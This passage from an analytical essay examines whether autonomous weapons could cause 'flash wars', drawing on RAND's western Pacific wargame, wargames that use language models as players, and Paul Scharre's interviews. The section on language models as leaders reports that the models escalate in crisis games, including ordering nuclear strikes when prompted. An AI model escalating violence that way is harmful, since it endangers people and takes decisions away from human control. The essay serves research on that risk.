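Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* examines whether commanders would field weapons that they could not fully control. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a notice of a talk on the same research, he focused on how autonomous weapons may act faster and leave people with less control. Commanders want the speed but have good reason to avoid losing control. The 2019 nuclear paper argues that the governments most afraid of losing their nuclear weapons to a first strike will be the most willing to use risky automation, which suggests that they might accept less control to gain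 speed.

Speed can also make war more likely without a runaway exchange between machines. In remarks reported in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed could bring a quicker victory or a quicker defeat. Fear of a quick defeat adds to the pressure to strike first that Altmann and Sauer described in 2017.

### RAND's game in the western Pacific

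*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame of a crisis run by RAND, an American research institute. In the game, China is the strongest power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to counterbalance it, and all four countries have autonomous weapons. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

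Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a summary of the moves. The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system, but this achieved little because the carrier was not very modern. The Americans and Japanese then held an exercise near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on full automatic, and China watched without responding. Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a Japanese port. The Americans did not understand its purpose, and the blockade failed.

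China then turned to submarine attacks, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The Americans and Japanese judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on their fleet, which took casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory and the game ended, though the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

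RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation". Wong said that the machines had escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The summary of the moves supports "didn't expect" more than "couldn't manage". People misunderstood what the Chinese AI was doing, and both sides seem to have thought that destroying uncrewed machines was a small step. But the Americans and Japanese chose to sink the submarine. A fleet with its missile defences on full automatic in disputed waters, the arrangement most like the start of a flash war, caused no incident during the exercise.

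The game mainly tested how people interpret machines' actions. Its results only partly support Leys's view that incidents between machines would be less dangerous, because an incident between drones may do little harm itself but still be the first of a series. RAND's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The early losses were only machines, but they led to an attack on people, and Wong said it was "a different game after that".

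Leys had also feared that replacing American soldiers in South Korea with robots would make the American promise to defend the country less believable, because losing robots would not force a president to respond. RAND's researchers concluded from their game that allies might not see such a change as a weaker commitment, although crewed forces might still be better at deterring an enemy.

The most worrying result RAND reported is that players in its game changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve. They used the degree of control to put pressure on the other side, which challenges the common claim that no sensible commander would give up control of a weapon in a crisis. Players in a game risk nothing, so real commanders may be more careful. Still, this is better evidence than Scharre had in 2018, when he and Horowitz could only imagine a government using autonomy this way.

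RAND also concluded that escalation is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in danger, as with China's AI and its crewed submarine. It is least likely when people make the decisions and the forces are mostly machines, which was closer to the American and Japanese approach. But that approach left China to choose when to escalate.

RAND called the study exploratory, and its conclusions about escalation come from one game in which every country had autonomous weapons. The same crisis might have turned violent without them. Leys had asked researchers to run the same simulated crisis with and without the weapons, which would solve this problem if they ran it enough times. If autonomous weapons raised the chance of violence in such a crisis from 50 to 80 percent, a violent game would be only 1.6 times as likely with them as without them, so one such game would be weak evidence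 of their effect. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about forty games with the weapons and forty without to have a good chance of detecting even an effect this large.

### Language models as leaders

Eighty war games with senior officials would be very expensive to run, but software can play as often as researchers like. Several newer studies therefore use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, as players. These games can test how readily the models escalate.

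*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts, who played separately through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their responses were broadly similar, but the particular actions they chose differed considerably. The models also made much the same choices whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which suggests that they were poor substitutes for a group of people who disagree. Those models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would behave.

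In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) described a game in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute. They wrote that nobody knows where the escalation comes from. A model may escalate because it has learned from histories and novels in which crises become wars, and it might do the same in a real command system. Or it may escalate because the game rewards winning and offers few peaceful moves, in which case the result is mostly about the game. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the same model's instructions and available moves, and by having people play the identical game.

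Other games put people on one side and AI on the other. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The human players face an adversary that uses AI, and they have to work out whether the platform is a business venture or a military move. Both sides have incomplete information. The game covers about 24 hours in five turns, nearly five hours each, so it tests how people cope with an AI opponent at a pace governments can already manage.

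In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined a related problem by running crisis games to see how experienced players respond when they are unsure what a rival's AI can do. These games again tested people's judgement. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) gave machines a direct part in combat in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted a commercial board game to include fully autonomous fighting vehicles, but to study how well the vehicles would fight, not whether they would start a war.

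### The step that these games leave out

None of these games measured what happens when opposing weapons react to each other at their own speed. In most of them, the players represent governments or commanders, and play pauses until each side moves. A language model in the role of a president may order a nuclear strike, but only when the organisers prompt it for a decision. The fear of a flash war is about what two automatic systems might do without being prompted.

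DARPA's 2016 cyber contest came closer, since seven computer systems attacked each other without human help. But the organisers had instructed them to attack, so the contest could show how fast such systems fight, but not whether two systems meant to keep the peace would start fighting.

A more useful test would be fairly simple to build. Two teams would write software for opposing drones and missile batteries in a simulated border crisis, without seeing each other's work. Each would have orders to defend its own side and avoid a war. The researchers would introduce one fault, such as a false report of a missile launch, and count the shots that followed. If each salvo were larger than the last, the two sets of rules would form a runaway loop like the booksellers'.

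The researchers could then run the same software with a ten-minute delay before every response. If the exchange grew just as large, the cause would be the programmed rules and not the speed. They could also add human supervisors and shorten the delay step by step to find when the supervisors could no longer help. Armed forces may have run tests like this in secret, but they would have had to guess how the enemy's software worked, which is what they most need to know.

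One game, which CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, did address prevention. It dealt with encounters between American and Chinese drones and uncrewed ships, according to Breaking Defense, an American news site. The experts who took part concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such machines even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. Their conclusion rests on judgement rather than measurement, but it makes sense, since one cautious side can be enough to prevent a runaway exchange.

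### The same two examples

The phrase spread faster than the evidence grew. In November 2018 Ulrike Franke, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, published the article *Flash Wars*. Leys quoted it in 2020 in a section on the "flash crash" fear. The main evidence in that section was the 2010 market crash and the textbook about flies, both of which Velez-Green had used in 2015. CSIS later listed "flash wars" among the dangers that other writers expected from military AI.

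CNAS (2021) put the claim more cautiously. It reported that Chinese and American scholars had suggested that AI could speed up war beyond human control, and warned that if this happened, people might lose the ability to manage escalation or end the fighting. The report does not show that this will happen.

Most reports that use the term rely on the same crash and the same textbook, neither of which involved a weapon. Someone who reads several of them could easily think that each has its own evidence. RAND's game is the main exception, and its players ended up at war mostly through misunderstanding.

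The wider debate about military AI has drawn more criticism than the idea of a flash war. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complained of "a great deal of hype" about what military AI would do to deterrence. Her leading example was the argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that one power might attack another to stop it from building superintelligent AI. Leaders would start such a war deliberately, so her criticism does not settle whether machines could start one by accident.

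### What Scharre says now

Scharre has become more cautious about the claim. In the 80,000 Hours interview of December 2025, he raised it as a question: "Could we have something like a flash war?" He expected small swarms of drones to enter service in perhaps 15 to 20 years, and something like war at machine speed in 30 or 40. His employer, CNAS, was less cautious in *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), which advertised the interview as an explanation of why "we are hurtling toward" a point where war outpaces human control.

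He admitted in the same interview that progress in AI kept surprising him, and that things he had expected by 2040 were already happening. He thought the main obstacle was the armed forces, which are slow to buy new technology and even slower to work out how to use it.

He now says much the same about the speed of fighting as Tousley did in the 2018 book. An exchange of missiles could take several hours, perhaps ten before "the dust settles", and a ground invasion would still take at least days. He again makes an exception for cyberspace, where he expects attackers and defenders to hand control to machines much sooner. A ten-hour exchange gives political leaders time to telephone each other, though the officers defending a base may still have only minutes.

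A war in cyberspace might spread beyond it. If automated attacks on military networks happened to disable part of a country's missile-warning system, its leaders could take this as preparation for a nuclear strike. The automated exchange might end within minutes, but people would then have to decide what it meant with less information than usual. This seems a more plausible route to a major war than drones and missile batteries fighting each other at machine speed, though it depends on a human decision.

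Scharre also undercut the idea that rivalry is already forcing armies to automate. He said that the United States and China were "clearly not" in an arms race over AI as scholars use the term, because neither was known to be spending unusually large sums on it. He cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI accounted for about 1 percent of the American defence budget. He acknowledged that spending is an imperfect measure, since software costs almost nothing to copy. Even so, such low spending makes it hard to argue that competition leaves a military no choice but to automate.

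Scharre did not think a collision between drones would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse. His case for human control now depends more on judgement than on reaction time. An officer can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and they will understand roughly what that means. Rodriguez suggested that modern language models might understand it too, and might have judged the false alarm of 1983 as well as Petrov did. "They might, maybe," Scharre replied, but he doubted they would do so reliably, because nobody has data from real surprise attacks to train or test them on.

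### Has it ever happened?

Leys wrote in 2020 that there was no known case of opposing autonomous weapons setting off a rapid, unintended escalation. Five years later Scharre still had to use the stock market as his example, and said there "aren't really historical examples of accidental wars", although leaders have often miscalculated. The reported trial near Bakhmut, in which machines are said to have attacked soldiers on their own, differs from a flash war because the targets were people and the two countries were already at war.

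No flash war is known to have happened, but this is less reassuring because there have been few opportunities for one. Few weapons have been allowed to choose their own targets, and fewer still have faced a rival's automatic weapons in peacetime. In Ukraine, where the most drones are used in combat, people still controlled most of them when Scharre gave his interview. An exchange between two machines there would also be hard to notice among thousands of ordinary attacks.

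A small case might go unrecognised even in peacetime. Investigators would need records from both sides showing that no person had approved the shots, and the machines holding those records might be destroyed. Governments would also have reasons to hide what happened, because admitting they had lost control of a weapon would embarrass them and show their enemies a weakness. Outsiders might see only two armies accusing each other of firing first.
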